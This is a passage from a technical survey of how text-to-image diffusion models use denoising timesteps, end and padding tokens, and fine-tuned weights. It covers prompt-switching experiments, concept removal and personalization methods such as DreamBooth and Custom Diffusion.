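Causal tracing and LocoGen both intervened in a layer at every denoising step, so neither could show at which steps that layer matters. Papers number the steps in opposite directions, so this section uses percentages, from 0% for pure noise to 100% for the finished picture.

### Why broad structure comes first

The formula for mixing noise into a latent gives a signal-to-noise ratio for each timestep:

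$$\text{SNR}(t) = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}$$

At a ratio of 0.01, the image has a tenth of the noise's amplitude, so the value at any single position is almost useless. But the noise varies randomly between positions, so averaging over a patch of 16 × 16 positions makes it 16 times weaker, and therefore weaker than the image. A dark hill that fills the patch can then be visible even though a brushstroke one position wide is not. This is why the U-Net's early estimates of the finished picture contain little more than broad shapes and colours, and later steps add detail. Some autoregressive generators are explicitly designed to follow this order, drawing a small picture first and then larger ones.

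Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, looked for the boundaries between these stages. They added noise to photographs of faces and had a trained model reconstruct them. When the signal-to-noise ratio of the noised photograph was below 0.01, the reconstruction shared only coarse features with the original, such as its overall colours. Between 0.01 and 1 it also kept recognisable content, and above 1 it was almost identical to the original. They called the three ranges the coarse, content and clean-up stages.

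They then shifted training toward the first two stages by dividing the usual training weight at each timestep by $(1+\text{SNR}(t))^\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, this halves the weight at an SNR of 1 and leaves only about 1% of it at an SNR of 100. The change improved the models' FID (Fréchet inception distance), a measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, from 7.86 to 6.92 for faces and from 9.60 to 6.95 for birds. These models worked on pixels and without prompts, so we can't infer from the stage boundaries when a word takes effect in Stable Diffusion.

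In *eDiff-I*, Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) switched prompts during generation to test when the words affect the image. Using the new prompt for only the last 7% of the steps had no visible effect, while using it for the last 60% completely overrode the first prompt. Switching between those points produced a mix of the two. The test used one pair of prompts, but the team's attention maps were consistent with the result, since image positions attended strongly to the words at high noise and weakly at low noise.

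They concluded that one network shouldn't have to do such different jobs. They trained a shared model, then fine-tuned copies of it for separate ranges of noise. The final system has one network for very high noise, one for low noise and one for everything in between. Each step runs only one of them. FID on a standard set of captions was 7.26 with one base network, 7.11 with two networks and 6.95 with three, although the text of the paper gives 7.04 for three. These gains are modest, since each extra network added about a billion weights. In such a model, a concept could have a different location in each network.

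Newer transformer designs also account for the timestep. *TSGate* (2026) adds a gate with its own timestep term to the attention layers, partly to preserve the early exchange between text and image. A gate without that term worked less well in a diffusion transformer.

### How late a new word can still take effect

Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, turned prompt switching into a measurement. They start with a base prompt $P_b$, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and at step $t_s$ switch to a prompt $P_c$ that adds a concept $c$, such as "a realistic photo of an old person". Qwen-VL, a model that answers questions about images, then judges whether the person in the finished picture is old. Concept Insertion Success is the share of $N$ starting noises for which the answer is yes:

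$$\text{CIS}(t_s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big[c \text{ appears in } x_0^{(i)}\big(P_b \xrightarrow{t_s} P_c\big)\Big]$$

The experiment used 100 starting noises and tested a switch at every step, which gives one success-rate curve per concept and setting. The rate is high for early switches and falls towards zero for late ones. The most useful points on the curve are the latest steps at which a switch still inserts the concept 70% and 50% of the time.

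The study covers five models and about 800 combinations of concept and setting, with eight settings per concept. The concepts include ages, ethnicities, animals, clothing, actions, materials, colours, weather and styles such as sketch or painting. Style, colour, season, weather and time of day had the earliest deadlines, and their curves also fell most steeply. Age and gender came in the middle, and accessories such as glasses came late:

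| Model | Accessory succeeds 70% of the time until | 50% of the time until |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42% | 54% |
| SDXL | 47% | 59% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38% | 47% |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev are rectified-flow models, which learn to move from noise to image along nearly straight paths. Their deadlines were generally earlier than those of Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and PixArt-alpha, and their curves were steeper. PixArt-alpha is a transformer like the two rectified-flow models, so the training method seems to matter more than the architecture. But Sammani and colleagues compared the models by timestep divided by 1,000, and the same timestep can mean a different amount of noise in each model. Some of the difference may therefore come from the noise schedules, and plotting success against the signal-to-noise ratio would show how much.

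Deadlines also depended on the setting. In SDXL, medical scrubs could be added later in a hospital scene than in a street scene, while a suit could be added later in the street scene. A baby could be added later at a playground than at a bus stop. Sammani and colleagues conclude that a concept has an earlier deadline where it is out of place. A likely reason is that the base prompt has already produced a scene that leaves less room for it. A single average deadline for "clothing" or "age" therefore hides large differences.

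The measurements held up well across four question-answering models and several wordings of the base prompt. A bigger concern is how the team prepared the starting noises. It discarded any that already produced the concept under the base prompt, since a picture of "a landscape", for example, often includes a mountain. If too few remained, it also steered the base run away from the concept. That could make some concepts harder to insert than after an ordinary prompt, and so make their deadlines look too early.

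They also tried the reverse, starting with the concept in the prompt and then dropping it, which is closer to what someone who wants to remove Van Gogh's style would do. Removal usually stopped working much earlier than insertion, though the timing varied. They think the early steps prime the model towards the concept. The neutral prompt probably matters too, because "a photo of a person" is compatible with an old person and so doesn't steer the model away from wrinkles. The researchers treat the removal curves as secondary because these were less stable. The removal score is also confusing, since the paper describes it as the chance of successful removal but then counts low values as success.

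Knowing when a concept is fixed helps with editing a single picture. The team compared its method with two existing ones, NTI+P2P and Stable Flow, on 88 pairs of prompts in 20 versions each. Switching to the new prompt at the 50% point kept the edited picture closer to the original (a CLIP similarity of 0.889, against 0.867 for NTI+P2P and 0.832 for Stable Flow) and matched the new prompt slightly better. The team recommends switching between the 50% and 70% points. Switching at 70% made the edit stronger, but similarity to the original fell to 0.835, below that of NTI+P2P.

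### Painters whose style comes early or late

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *ProSpect*, reached a different conclusion about style. They divided generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4 into ten equal stages and gave each its own prompt. Layout came first, then content, then material and style. Adding "yarn" to the prompt for a sphere during the first 20% of the steps changed the background but not the sphere. Adding it during the last 20% gave the sphere a woollen texture.

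The two studies measure different things. Sammani and colleagues ask whether the whole picture has become, say, a sketch, and a late change of texture may not be enough for a yes. ProSpect also contains an experiment that suggests why "style" has no single time. Zhang and colleagues replaced a painter's name with "a painting" during part of generation:

| Name missing from | Monet | Picasso |
|---|---|---|
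| 0–50% | Content changes, style stays | Style disappears |
| 50–80% | Brushstrokes disappear | Little change |

This makes sense if Monet's style is mostly brushwork and Picasso's is mostly abstract shapes, since the model has to form shapes early but can add brushwork later. The evidence is one example per painter, but the contrast is hard to explain if all styles form at the same time.

Changing the prompt in only one of the ten stages often made little difference, so Zhang and colleagues changed it in more stages until other attributes began to get worse. A concept seems to build up over several steps, much as style seems to over several layers.

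In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) intervened on activations using features found with sparse autoencoders. They could change the composition in the early steps, the style in the middle steps and only minor texture at the end. They could also predict the final composition surprisingly well before the first step had finished. They could still change it after that, so an aspect of the picture can be predictable before it is fixed.

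### Varying the layer and the step together

Agarwal and colleagues also changed the conflicting prompts they gave to Stable Diffusion's layers during denoising. In the run that produced a red standing cat in oil paint, layers 6–9 received "cow" and "standing" for the first 20% of the steps, then "cat" and "sitting" until 80%, then "cow" again. The posture in the picture came from the first period and the animal from the second. Layout and object therefore enter through the same layers at different times, so searching over layers alone would not separate them.

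Colour and style entered through layers 3–5 and 10–13 during the first 40% of denoising. Prompts had no visible effect during the last 20%, which disagrees with the woollen sphere result in *ProSpect*. The study covered only colour, style, object and layout, so it could have missed a change in fine texture.

The researchers used this map to build MATTE, a method that learns four tokens from a reference image, one each for colour, style, object and layout. Each token is active only in its own layers and steps. Colour and style share the same layers and steps, so MATTE needs an extra training objective to keep them apart. With that and a similar objective for objects, the similarity between pictures made with the learned colour and those made with the true one rose from 0.62 to 0.71. MATTE did better on all six pairs of attributes than *P+*, which varies only the layer, and *ProSpect*, which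 varies only the step. For colour combined with a style from the prompt, for example, its CLIP score was 0.26, against 0.20 and 0.19.

### When cross-attention stops changing

*Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the output of cross-attention changes from one denoising step to the next. For 1,000 captions in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the changes approached zero after 5 to 10 of the 25 steps. The down, middle and up blocks followed the same pattern at slightly different speeds.

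An output that has stopped changing can still influence the picture, because the layer goes on adding it to the image features. The researchers therefore also replaced the caption with an empty one for part of generation. The table gives FID:

| Model | Caption throughout | Caption in the first 10 steps only | Caption in the last 15 steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 23.9 | 23.0 | 37.3 |
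| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 22.6 | 21.8 | 53.3 |
| SDXL | 24.6 | 23.2 | 108.7 |

Dropping the caption after 40% of the steps did no harm by this measure. But the first steps matter less than the table suggests. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, leaving out the caption for the first 25% of a 100-step run raised FID only from 22.2 to 26.4, while leaving it out for the first 40% of a 50-step run raised FID from 22.4 to 48.4.

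Removing the caption also disables guidance, which magnifies the difference between the predictions with and without the caption. Losing guidance could cause some of the early damage, and perhaps the small late improvement. Keeping the caption but switching off guidance during the same steps would separate the two effects.

FID also measures realism across a set of pictures, not whether a particular picture matches its caption. Liu and colleagues used their finding to speed up generation with TGATE, a method that stores the cross-attention outputs at a chosen step and reuses them afterwards. In SDXL, storing them after ten steps lowered the CLIP score slightly, from 34.1 to 33.4. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the score for drawing the right texture fell from 47.2 to 45.3, the largest drop in points among six kinds of prompt. One would expect this drop if words still influence texture late in denoising.

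Self-attention, by contrast, mattered more in the later steps. In PixArt-alpha, reusing old self-attention outputs in the early steps raised FID from 11.3 to 11.8, while reusing them in the later steps raised it to 19.2.

### Removing Van Gogh early or late

Suppose Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts drawing "a house in the style of Van Gogh" in 50 steps, and at some point "a painting" replaces "Van Gogh" in all layers until the end. An early and a late switch answer different questions:

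| Switch after | If the style remains | If the style disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | Five steps with the name were enough to fix it | The model still needed the name after step 5 |
| Step 40 | The last ten steps can finish the style without the name | The name still shapes the picture near the end |

If the style remains after the late switch, the artist's name is no longer needed, but the style may not be complete yet. The latent already contains thick strokes, and the U-Net may continue them as it would any other texture. If the style remains after the early switch, "a painting" may be too weak a prompt to remove it. Repeating the run with "Monet" as the substitute would test that.

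The results for Monet and Picasso suggest that neither outcome would be clear-cut. Van Gogh's swirling skies are large shapes, which should form early, while his short, thick strokes should form later. Removing his name from the prompt around the middle might keep the swirls but smooth out the strokes. Starting with "a painting" and adding his name at the same step might give an ordinary sky in thick paint. Scoring the sky and brushwork separately would reveal these differences, which a single style score would average out.

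### What timing does to claims about layers

LocoGen's finding that layers 8 and 9 control style in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is based on the combined effect of all 50 denoising steps. If the text has most of its effect in the first 40% of those steps, the search mainly picked the layers that matter then. A layer that affects only the brushwork added in late steps would barely change the CLIP score, so the search could easily miss it.

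Timing may also explain part of the disagreement with Agarwal and colleagues, who found that style enters through other layers. Their attention maps link layers 6, 8 and 9 to layout in the first few steps, so substituting the prompt in layers 8 and 9 at every step would remove the painter's name while the model is arranging the picture. Some of the style loss that LocoGen recorded may have been a loss of Van Gogh's typical composition. Substituting the prompt in those two layers for only the first ten steps would test this. If the swirling sky disappears but the brushwork survives, the layers control his composition more than his brushwork.

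Self-attention is important late in generation, which suggests that in causal tracing, restoring the first self-attention layer only in the second half should bring back style almost as well as restoring it throughout.

A layer's role may stay the same even as its influence rises and falls. Going by Park and colleagues' step-by-step scores, a head that responds to colour early in denoising still does so later, even if its response affects the picture less by then.

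An ordinary weight edit acts at every step, because the model uses the same key and value matrices throughout generation. Substituting a prompt at every step therefore fairly tests whether such an edit can remove a concept, but it doesn't show at which steps the edit is necessary. An editor could keep two copies of the matrices and use the edited one only during those steps. For a painter like Monet, that might remove the brushwork and leave the composition alone. In a model like *eDiff-I*, which has a separate network for each range of noise, the editor would have to choose which networks to change, and changing only one would leave the concept intact in the others.

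## Which text tokens carry the concept: subject, end-of-sequence and padding tokens

Causal tracing showed that one position in CLIP's text encoder, the last subject token, was enough to restore a concept. But the U-Net receives 77 text vectors, and in "a house in the style of Van Gogh" the painter's name takes up only two. Most of the others belong to end-of-sequence and padding tokens, which are added automatically. Several teams have swapped, deleted or replaced these added tokens, and in some models the image depends more on them than on the words of the prompt.

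### How eight words become 77 vectors

Prompts vary in length, so the software adds padding tokens to bring each one to a fixed length, 77 tokens for CLIP and 512 for FLUX. This makes prompts easier to process in batches. Language models mask the padding so that it has no effect, but text-to-image models can use it like any other token, according to *Padding Tone* (2025).

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 pad prompts with repeated end tokens. If every word is one token, the Van Gogh prompt becomes a start token, eight word tokens and 68 end tokens. In CLIP's text encoder, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so the end tokens can contain information from the whole prompt, while the start token can contain none of it.

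CLIP's training also leads the vector at the first end token to summarise the whole caption. *Magnet* (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, 2024) explains that CLIP learns to match captions with images by comparing the image with that vector, while the word vectors get no direct supervision.

In T5, whose attention runs both ways, a concept has no obvious last token at which to look for it.

### Swapping the end tokens of two prompts

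If the end tokens summarise the prompt, giving one prompt the end tokens of another should change the picture. Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3,000 pairs of prompts. Two thousand pairs followed a template, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", and the rest were longer natural sentences. They generated each picture from the words of one prompt and the end tokens of the other, then scored it against both prompts. They also tried swapping only the keys or only the values of the cross-attention layers.

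| Swapped in | CLIP score with the prompt that supplied the words | CLIP score with the prompt that supplied the end tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 0.236 | 0.276 |
| Values only | 0.254 | 0.263 |
| Keys only | 0.313 | 0.188 |

With a full swap, the picture matched the prompt that supplied the end tokens better than the prompt that supplied the words. Two other automatic measures of how well a picture fits a text gave the same ranking. An unchanged prompt scores about 0.31 on the same set and, judging by the last row, an unrelated one scores about 0.19. Both scores in the first row lie between these values, so the words still contributed. In one published example, the words "a brown chair" with the end tokens of "a blue bird" produced a bird with some brown in it. Yi and colleagues suggest that the end tokens fix the shape early, while a colour from the words can still appear because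 it doesn't conflict with that shape.

Swapping only the keys had almost no effect. The start token receives more than 90% of the cross-attention weight on average, leaving less than 10% for the other 76 tokens. Changing the keys of the end tokens only redistributes this small share, while changing their values alters what the layer adds to the image.

The end tokens may also dominate because there are so many of them. Repeating the words of the prompt to fill more positions moved the picture back towards the words. This is only partial evidence, because the repetition added copies of the words as well as removing end tokens. The earliest end tokens seemed to have the most influence.

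In another test, they replaced either the word vectors or the end-token vectors with zeros. The CLIP score fell from 0.311 to 0.300 without the words, and to 0.241 without the end tokens. The comparison is uneven because a three-word prompt has only three word vectors but 73 end-token vectors, and the U-Net was not trained on all-zero vectors.

Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, got a similar result in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a gentler replacement. They replaced the word vectors with end vectors from the same prompt, which lowered the match with short captions from 0.82 to 0.77 on their version of the CLIP score, which gives higher values. When they added 56 descriptive words to each caption, the replacement lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.70, so the end tokens summarise long prompts less completely.

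### Removing glasses from a portrait

Removing a concept means dealing with both copies of it. Stable Diffusion usually draws glasses when asked for "a man without glasses". Li, van de Weijer and colleagues set different text vectors to zero and checked whether the glasses disappeared. Their scores are an object detector's confidence that glasses are present, averaged over 1,000 pictures, not the share of pictures with glasses.

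| Vectors set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Glasses (0.819) |
| "Glasses" | Glasses remain |
| All end tokens | Glasses remain |
| "Glasses" and all end tokens | Glasses gone (0.084) |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe this case with an OR gate, where breaking either input alone changes nothing. A researcher who deleted only the word "glasses" would wrongly conclude that the text has little to do with the glasses in the picture.

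Even deleting both copies worked less well in longer prompts. When the researchers added 8, 16 or 32 words after the phrase, the detector's score after deletion was 0.393, 0.455 and 0.427, respectively. They attribute this to the added words also having picked up information about the glasses. The deletion still worked on some long prompts in which most words named objects.

They then looked for a less destructive way to remove the concept. The end vectors are highly redundant, and about eight independent directions were enough to reproduce the original pictures almost exactly. So they stacked the vector for "glasses" and all the end vectors into one matrix, split it by singular value decomposition and shrank each singular value $\sigma$:

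$$\hat\sigma = e^{-\sigma}\,\sigma$$

This shrinks the largest values most, on the assumption that these vectors mainly have the unwanted object in common. By itself, the step reduced the detector's score only from 0.451 to 0.367 for objects named in 100 everyday captions. The score fell to 0.132 when the researchers also optimised the text vectors during generation, to weaken attention to the object and preserve attention to everything else. The combined method removed cars more thoroughly (0.042 against 0.222) than ESD, which retrains the model, but it also changed the set of pictures more.

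### Where the colour of an object is held

Zhuang and colleagues studied why Stable Diffusion often gives objects the wrong colour. They encoded 60 familiar objects alone and with each of seven colours, then measured how far the colour word moved the object's vector and the end vector. The object's vector moved by very different amounts depending on the pair, and unnatural combinations such as "blue banana" stood out. The end vector changed more evenly. They suggest that the end vector works like a list of the important words in the prompt, and that word vectors are erratic because CLIP's training never supervised them.

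They tested what this does to the picture by mixing vectors from prompts with and without the colour. For "blue apple", they could give the word "apple" or the end tokens the vectors they would have in plain "apple":

- With the colour information in place everywhere, or missing only from "apple", the pictures looked less realistic and more like paintings.
- With it missing from the end tokens, the pictures looked realistic but lost the unusual colour. The vector for "blue" was still in the prompt, and it wasn't enough.

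Later end tokens are also less reliable. Their similarity to the first end token falls with distance, and falls faster for "blue apple" than for "red chair". In a prompt with a bird and a car, the two words drew attention from separate parts of the image, but the padding tokens mixed the two objects. Zhuang and colleagues attribute colour leaks between objects to this mixing.

Their remedy nevertheless changes only the object words. It moves each object's vector towards its own colour and away from the colours of the other objects:

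$$\hat c = c + \alpha\,v^{+} - \beta\,v^{-}$$

Here $v^{+}$ is the average shift that the right colour causes in the vectors of five similar objects, and $v^{-}$ is the same for a wrong colour. The test used 240 prompts with two coloured objects each, and ten pictures per prompt. Human judges found the right colour on 74.0% of the objects that appeared, against 59.1% for ordinary Stable Diffusion. The share of requested objects that appeared rose only from 65.8% to 68.6%. So changing the subject tokens can improve colour a lot with little effect on whether the object appears, which agrees with the brown bird example.

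### Padding that models learn to use

The results so far come mostly from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. *Padding Tone* covers six other models and two places where padding could matter, the text encoder and the generator.

For the encoder, the researchers encoded each prompt as usual and also encoded a sequence made only of padding, which they call clean pads. They then built two mixed inputs, one that kept the word vectors and replaced the padding with clean pads, and one that kept the prompt's padding and replaced the words. They used 500 prompts with ten starting noises each and compared the pictures with those from the full prompt. The table gives KID (kernel inception distance), which, like FID, measures how much two sets of pictures differ, so a lower value means a closer match.

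| Model | Text encoder | KID, words kept | KID, padding kept | Where padding matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | CLIP, frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 | Nowhere |
| SDXL | Two CLIP encoders, frozen | not given | not given | Nowhere |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Two CLIP encoders and T5, frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 | Generator |
| FLUX | CLIP and T5, frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 | Generator |
| LDM | BERT, trained with the generator | 0.88 | 4.53 | Encoder |
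| LLaMA-UNet | LLaMA, fine-tuned with the generator | 7.37 | 0.48 | Encoder |

In models with a frozen text encoder, padding added nothing at this stage. Padding held much of the prompt's information when the encoder had been trained for image generation, and in LLaMA-UNet it held more than the words did. The padding closest to the words held the most. Images generated from the first fifth of LLaMA-UNet's padding had a CLIP score of 0.30, while those from the second and third fifths scored 0.23 and 0.17. When the researchers gradually removed the fine-tuning, the model used fewer padding tokens, which is good evidence that training put the information there.

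The finding for Stable Diffusion 2 seems to contradict the end-token swaps. Part of the explanation is that *Padding Tone* treats CLIP's first end token separately from the repeats. With everything else replaced, that token scored 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2, against 0.33 for the full prompt, and 0.30 in SDXL, against 0.34. It could hold almost all of the prompt's summary, with the repeats adding little. The replacements also differ. Clean pads closely resemble the empty prompt that the U-Net receives for guidance at every step, so they don't interfere with the words. End tokens from another prompt add a competing concept, and zeros are unlike anything the U-Net was trained on. The remaining difference may come from the model versions, and running the clean-pad test on version 1.5 would show whether it does.

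In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, image patches and text tokens update each other, so padding can pick up information during generation even if it starts out empty. To test this, the researchers replaced either the words or the padding with clean pads before every attention block, at every step. They give figures only for FLUX:

| Text vectors kept | CLIP score with the prompt | Similarity to the original picture |
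|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Padding | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.46 |

FLUX could match the prompt without the padding, but the padding held some visual information. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone produced a cosy look but didn't match the prompt well. The researchers conclude that padding in FLUX holds visual qualities, while the meaning stays mostly in the word tokens. If this is generally true, removing a painter's name from the word tokens partway through generation could leave some of the painter's style in the padding.

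The test may overstate the effect of padding, for the same reason as causal tracing. If the padding vectors come from a parallel run on the full prompt, as the paper's notation suggests, they have already exchanged information with that run's image and can carry some of that information into the new image.

### Chat-template tokens

Some recent generators use a language model as their text encoder and wrap each prompt in a chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Qwen-Image discards the opening part of the template but keeps five tokens after the prompt. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that image positions attend heavily to these tokens. On 553 short prompts, the five tokens received 76% of the attention to text. On prompts averaging 82 tokens, they received 29%, which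 was still about seven times as much per token as the words received. In FLUX.2, which keeps 33 template tokens, their share on short prompts was 92%.

Unlike CLIP's end tokens, Qwen-Image's template tokens contain very little of the prompt when they leave the encoder. Combining the words of one prompt with the template tokens of another still produced the first prompt's picture. Replacing the template tokens of 40 prompts with an average taken from 100 others gave pictures with a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals, although a few changed drastically when guidance was off. Qwen-Image's encoder is a language model, so its template tokens could have gathered information from the prompt too. But CLIP's training, unlike a language model's, rewards a summary at the end of the sequence.

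The template tokens seem to acquire the concept inside the generator. In one experiment, the model still drew an apple when the researchers stopped these tokens from attending to the prompt's words. When they stopped the tokens from attending to the image instead, the apple was lost within two blocks. The researchers infer that the concept passes from the words to the image in the first block, from the image to the template tokens in the second, and then back to the image.

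They also ran the prompts "an apple" and "a banana" side by side and copied the queries, keys and values of individual attention heads from the banana run into the apple run. When they started with the heads that attended most to the words, they did not get a banana. The apple did turn into a banana when they started with the heads that attended least, after they had copied about 18% of the 1,440 heads.

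Copying a head also copied its image positions, so this doesn't establish that the template tokens store the fruit. When the researchers copied only the text side, swapping the template tokens quickly spoiled the picture of the apple, while swapping the words left it almost unchanged until nearly all blocks were swapped. Neither swap produced a banana. They conclude that the words and especially the image positions carry part of the concept. The text-only result is hard to reconcile with the first swap experiment, where the words alone decided the picture. The head and span swaps used a single denoising step of a distilled model, which may explain the difference.

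There is better evidence that word-reading heads matter little in later steps. For the last 80% of the steps, Li, Li and colleagues switched off the 288 heads that attend most to the words, and accuracy on a test of object prompts fell only from 76.1 to 75.5. Switching off 288 random heads reduced it to 51.3.

### What this means for work on the last subject token

In CLIP, adding noise to "Van Gogh" also damages all the end tokens, and restoring "Gogh" in the first layer still affects them. Causal tracing therefore found a good place to intervene before the information reaches the end tokens, but the concept is unlikely to be only at the last subject token when the encoder finishes. Restoring just the first end token after the last block would test this, and the end-token swaps suggest that much of the concept would return.

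Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, remove one word at a time from a Stable Diffusion prompt, keep the starting noise fixed and measure which attention heads respond. In a CLIP encoder, removing a word also changes every later vector, including those of the end tokens, so a head may be responding to the change in the end tokens.

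An edit's effect depends on whether it comes before or after the text encoder passes information about the name to the end tokens. A change to the encoder's first layer can affect those tokens. An edit to the key and value matrices that uses only the vector of the last subject token may leave the painter's style in the values computed from the end tokens. LocoGen avoids this problem because its substitute prompt replaces all 77 vectors. The layers it finds could therefore be the right ones even if an edit there fails because it covers too few tokens. An edit to those layers should also cover the end tokens and, in prompts like "a Van Gogh painting of a house", the words after the name.

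LocoEdit fails on DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 encoder. With this kind of encoder, an edit would also have to cover the words before the concept's name. In generators where text and image update each other, the edit also has to come early enough. By the second block of Qwen-Image, some information about an apple named in the prompt is already in the image representation, and changing the word "apple" after that point cannot remove it.

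## What personalization fine-tuning shows about where subjects are stored

The experiments so far examined concepts that a model had already learned, whereas personalization adds a new one. With three to five photographs, a user can teach a model to draw one particular dog and then ask for that dog on a beach or in a watercolour. Designers of these methods must choose which weights to change, and some researchers have treated successful choices as evidence of where a model stores concepts. If training a small group of weights is enough to teach a model a new dog, perhaps the model stores dogs there.

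### One vector or every weight

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced Textual Inversion, which adds a made-up word to the vocabulary and trains only the vector that the text encoder receives for it. The text encoder and the denoiser stay frozen. The vector starts as a copy of an ordinary word's vector, such as that of "cat". The usual denoising training then adjusts it for 5,000 steps so that prompts like "a photo of" plus the new word reproduce the photographs of the subject.

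The resulting pictures were about as close to the subject's photographs, measured by CLIP similarity, as those photographs were to one another. Using two or three vectors per subject did not reproduce it any better and made it harder to place in new scenes. Gal and colleagues note that CLIP is not very sensitive to shape, and that their method often captures a subject's general character but not its exact form. The method can also learn an artist's style from a few pictures.

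At the other extreme, *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) trained every layer of the denoiser. Each photograph of the new dog was captioned "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little meaning of its own. Training on these photographs alone can lead the model to draw the new dog whenever a prompt mentions any dog. To prevent this, *DreamBooth* also trained on about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs drawn by the original model.

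DreamBooth reproduced subjects more faithfully than Textual Inversion. On Stable Diffusion, DreamBooth's pictures scored 0.668 for similarity to real pictures, measured with DINO features, and Textual Inversion's scored 0.569. Real photographs of the same subject scored 0.774. Raters judged DreamBooth's picture the better likeness in 68% of comparisons and Textual Inversion's in 22%.

Two further experiments, on Google's Imagen model, suggest that a new subject draws on many parts of a generator. In the first, Ruiz and colleagues varied the class word in the caption. The DINO score was 0.744 with the right word, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When they called a backpack a "can", the model sometimes drew a cylindrical backpack. Much of what it needed to draw the backpack therefore came from what it had already learned about backpacks. In the second experiment, they found that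 the two networks that enlarge Imagen's small first picture could add false patterns to the subject unless these networks were fine-tuned too. For most subjects, the first of the two needed fine-tuning.

### How far each type of layer moves

Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, looked for a smaller set of weights to train. They first fine-tuned the whole U-Net of Stable Diffusion and measured how far each layer $l$ had moved relative to its original size:

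$$\Delta_l = \frac{\|\theta_l' - \theta_l\|}{\|\theta_l\|}$$

Here $\theta_l$ and $\theta_l'$ are the layer's weights before and after training. The researchers averaged $\Delta_l$ over cross-attention layers, self-attention layers and everything else. The cross-attention weights changed significantly more than the other two groups, although they make up only 5% of the parameters. Their published chart shows the results for "moongate", a circular garden gate that the original model drew badly, and they report similar results for their other subjects.

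The measure favours layers whose weights start small. Adam, a common optimiser for this kind of training, strengthens this bias because its early steps are about the same size for every weight, whatever the strength of the gradient. For example, if training moved every weight by 0.001, a layer with weights of about 0.01 would change by 10%, but one with weights of about 0.05 would change by only 2%. Cross-attention could therefore change the most whatever the training pictures showed. One control would be to fine-tune for the same number of steps on ordinary captioned photographs that teach the model nothing new. If cross-attention still changed the most, the chart would be weak evidence of where the model stores moongates.

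### Training only the keys and values

Because only the keys and values of cross-attention read the prompt, Kumari and colleagues trained just those matrices, together with the vector for a new word, V\*, placed before the class name. They called the method Custom Diffusion. It changes about 75 MB of weights per subject, compared with 3 GB for DreamBooth. The table gives average CLIP scores for ten subjects:

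| What training changes | Match with the prompt | Similarity to the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One word vector (Textual Inversion) | 0.670 | 0.827 |
| All denoiser weights (DreamBooth) | 0.781 | 0.776 |
| All denoiser weights and V\* | 0.795 | 0.748 |
| Keys, values and V\* (Custom Diffusion) | 0.795 | 0.775 |

Raters preferred Custom Diffusion to the version that trained all the weights, but only by 55% to 45% for following the prompt and 54% to 46% for likeness. Training all the weights can produce any result that training 2% of them can, so the full version's lower similarity score probably reflects training settings, such as the number of steps. The result is good evidence that training keys and values is enough, but weaker evidence that they are the best place to train, because Kumari and colleagues don't report training an equally small set of weights elsewhere, such as in self-attention.

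Training the keys and values alone, with the vector for V\* kept fixed, lowered similarity to the photographs from 0.774 to 0.733 on nine of the subjects. The moongate did not need V\* because its name already described it.

The trained matrices also process every other word in a prompt. After training on moongates without any other pictures, the model drew moongate-like shapes when asked for a photo of a moon. Adding 200 real images with similar captions to the training set largely prevented this. Training changed the matrices mainly in a few directions, much as in the subspace experiments described earlier, and the change could be compressed fivefold with almost no loss.

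*Textual Localization* (2024) later compared training different cross-attention matrices. Training the keys and values together gave the best or second-best result on most measures for single subjects, and the best CLIP scores for pictures that had to contain several subjects. This supports choosing the keys and values within cross-attention, but the comparison again leaves out the rest of the U-Net.

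### Neurons that produce a subject when switched off

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, searched for what they call concept neurons, meaning single weights tied to one subject. They fed Stable Diffusion 1.4 a few photographs and a rare token, as in DreamBooth, and asked which weights would lower the training loss if they shrank. Scaling a weight $\theta$ down to $\alpha\theta$ changes the loss by approximately

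$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha\theta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx -(1-\alpha)\,\theta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}$$

so shrinking it helps whenever $\theta\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\theta$ is positive. About half of all weights could satisfy that condition by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore added up this product over several steps as the weights shrank, and selected only those whose total passed a threshold. They then set the selected weights, on average 1.3% of those in the attention layers, to zero.

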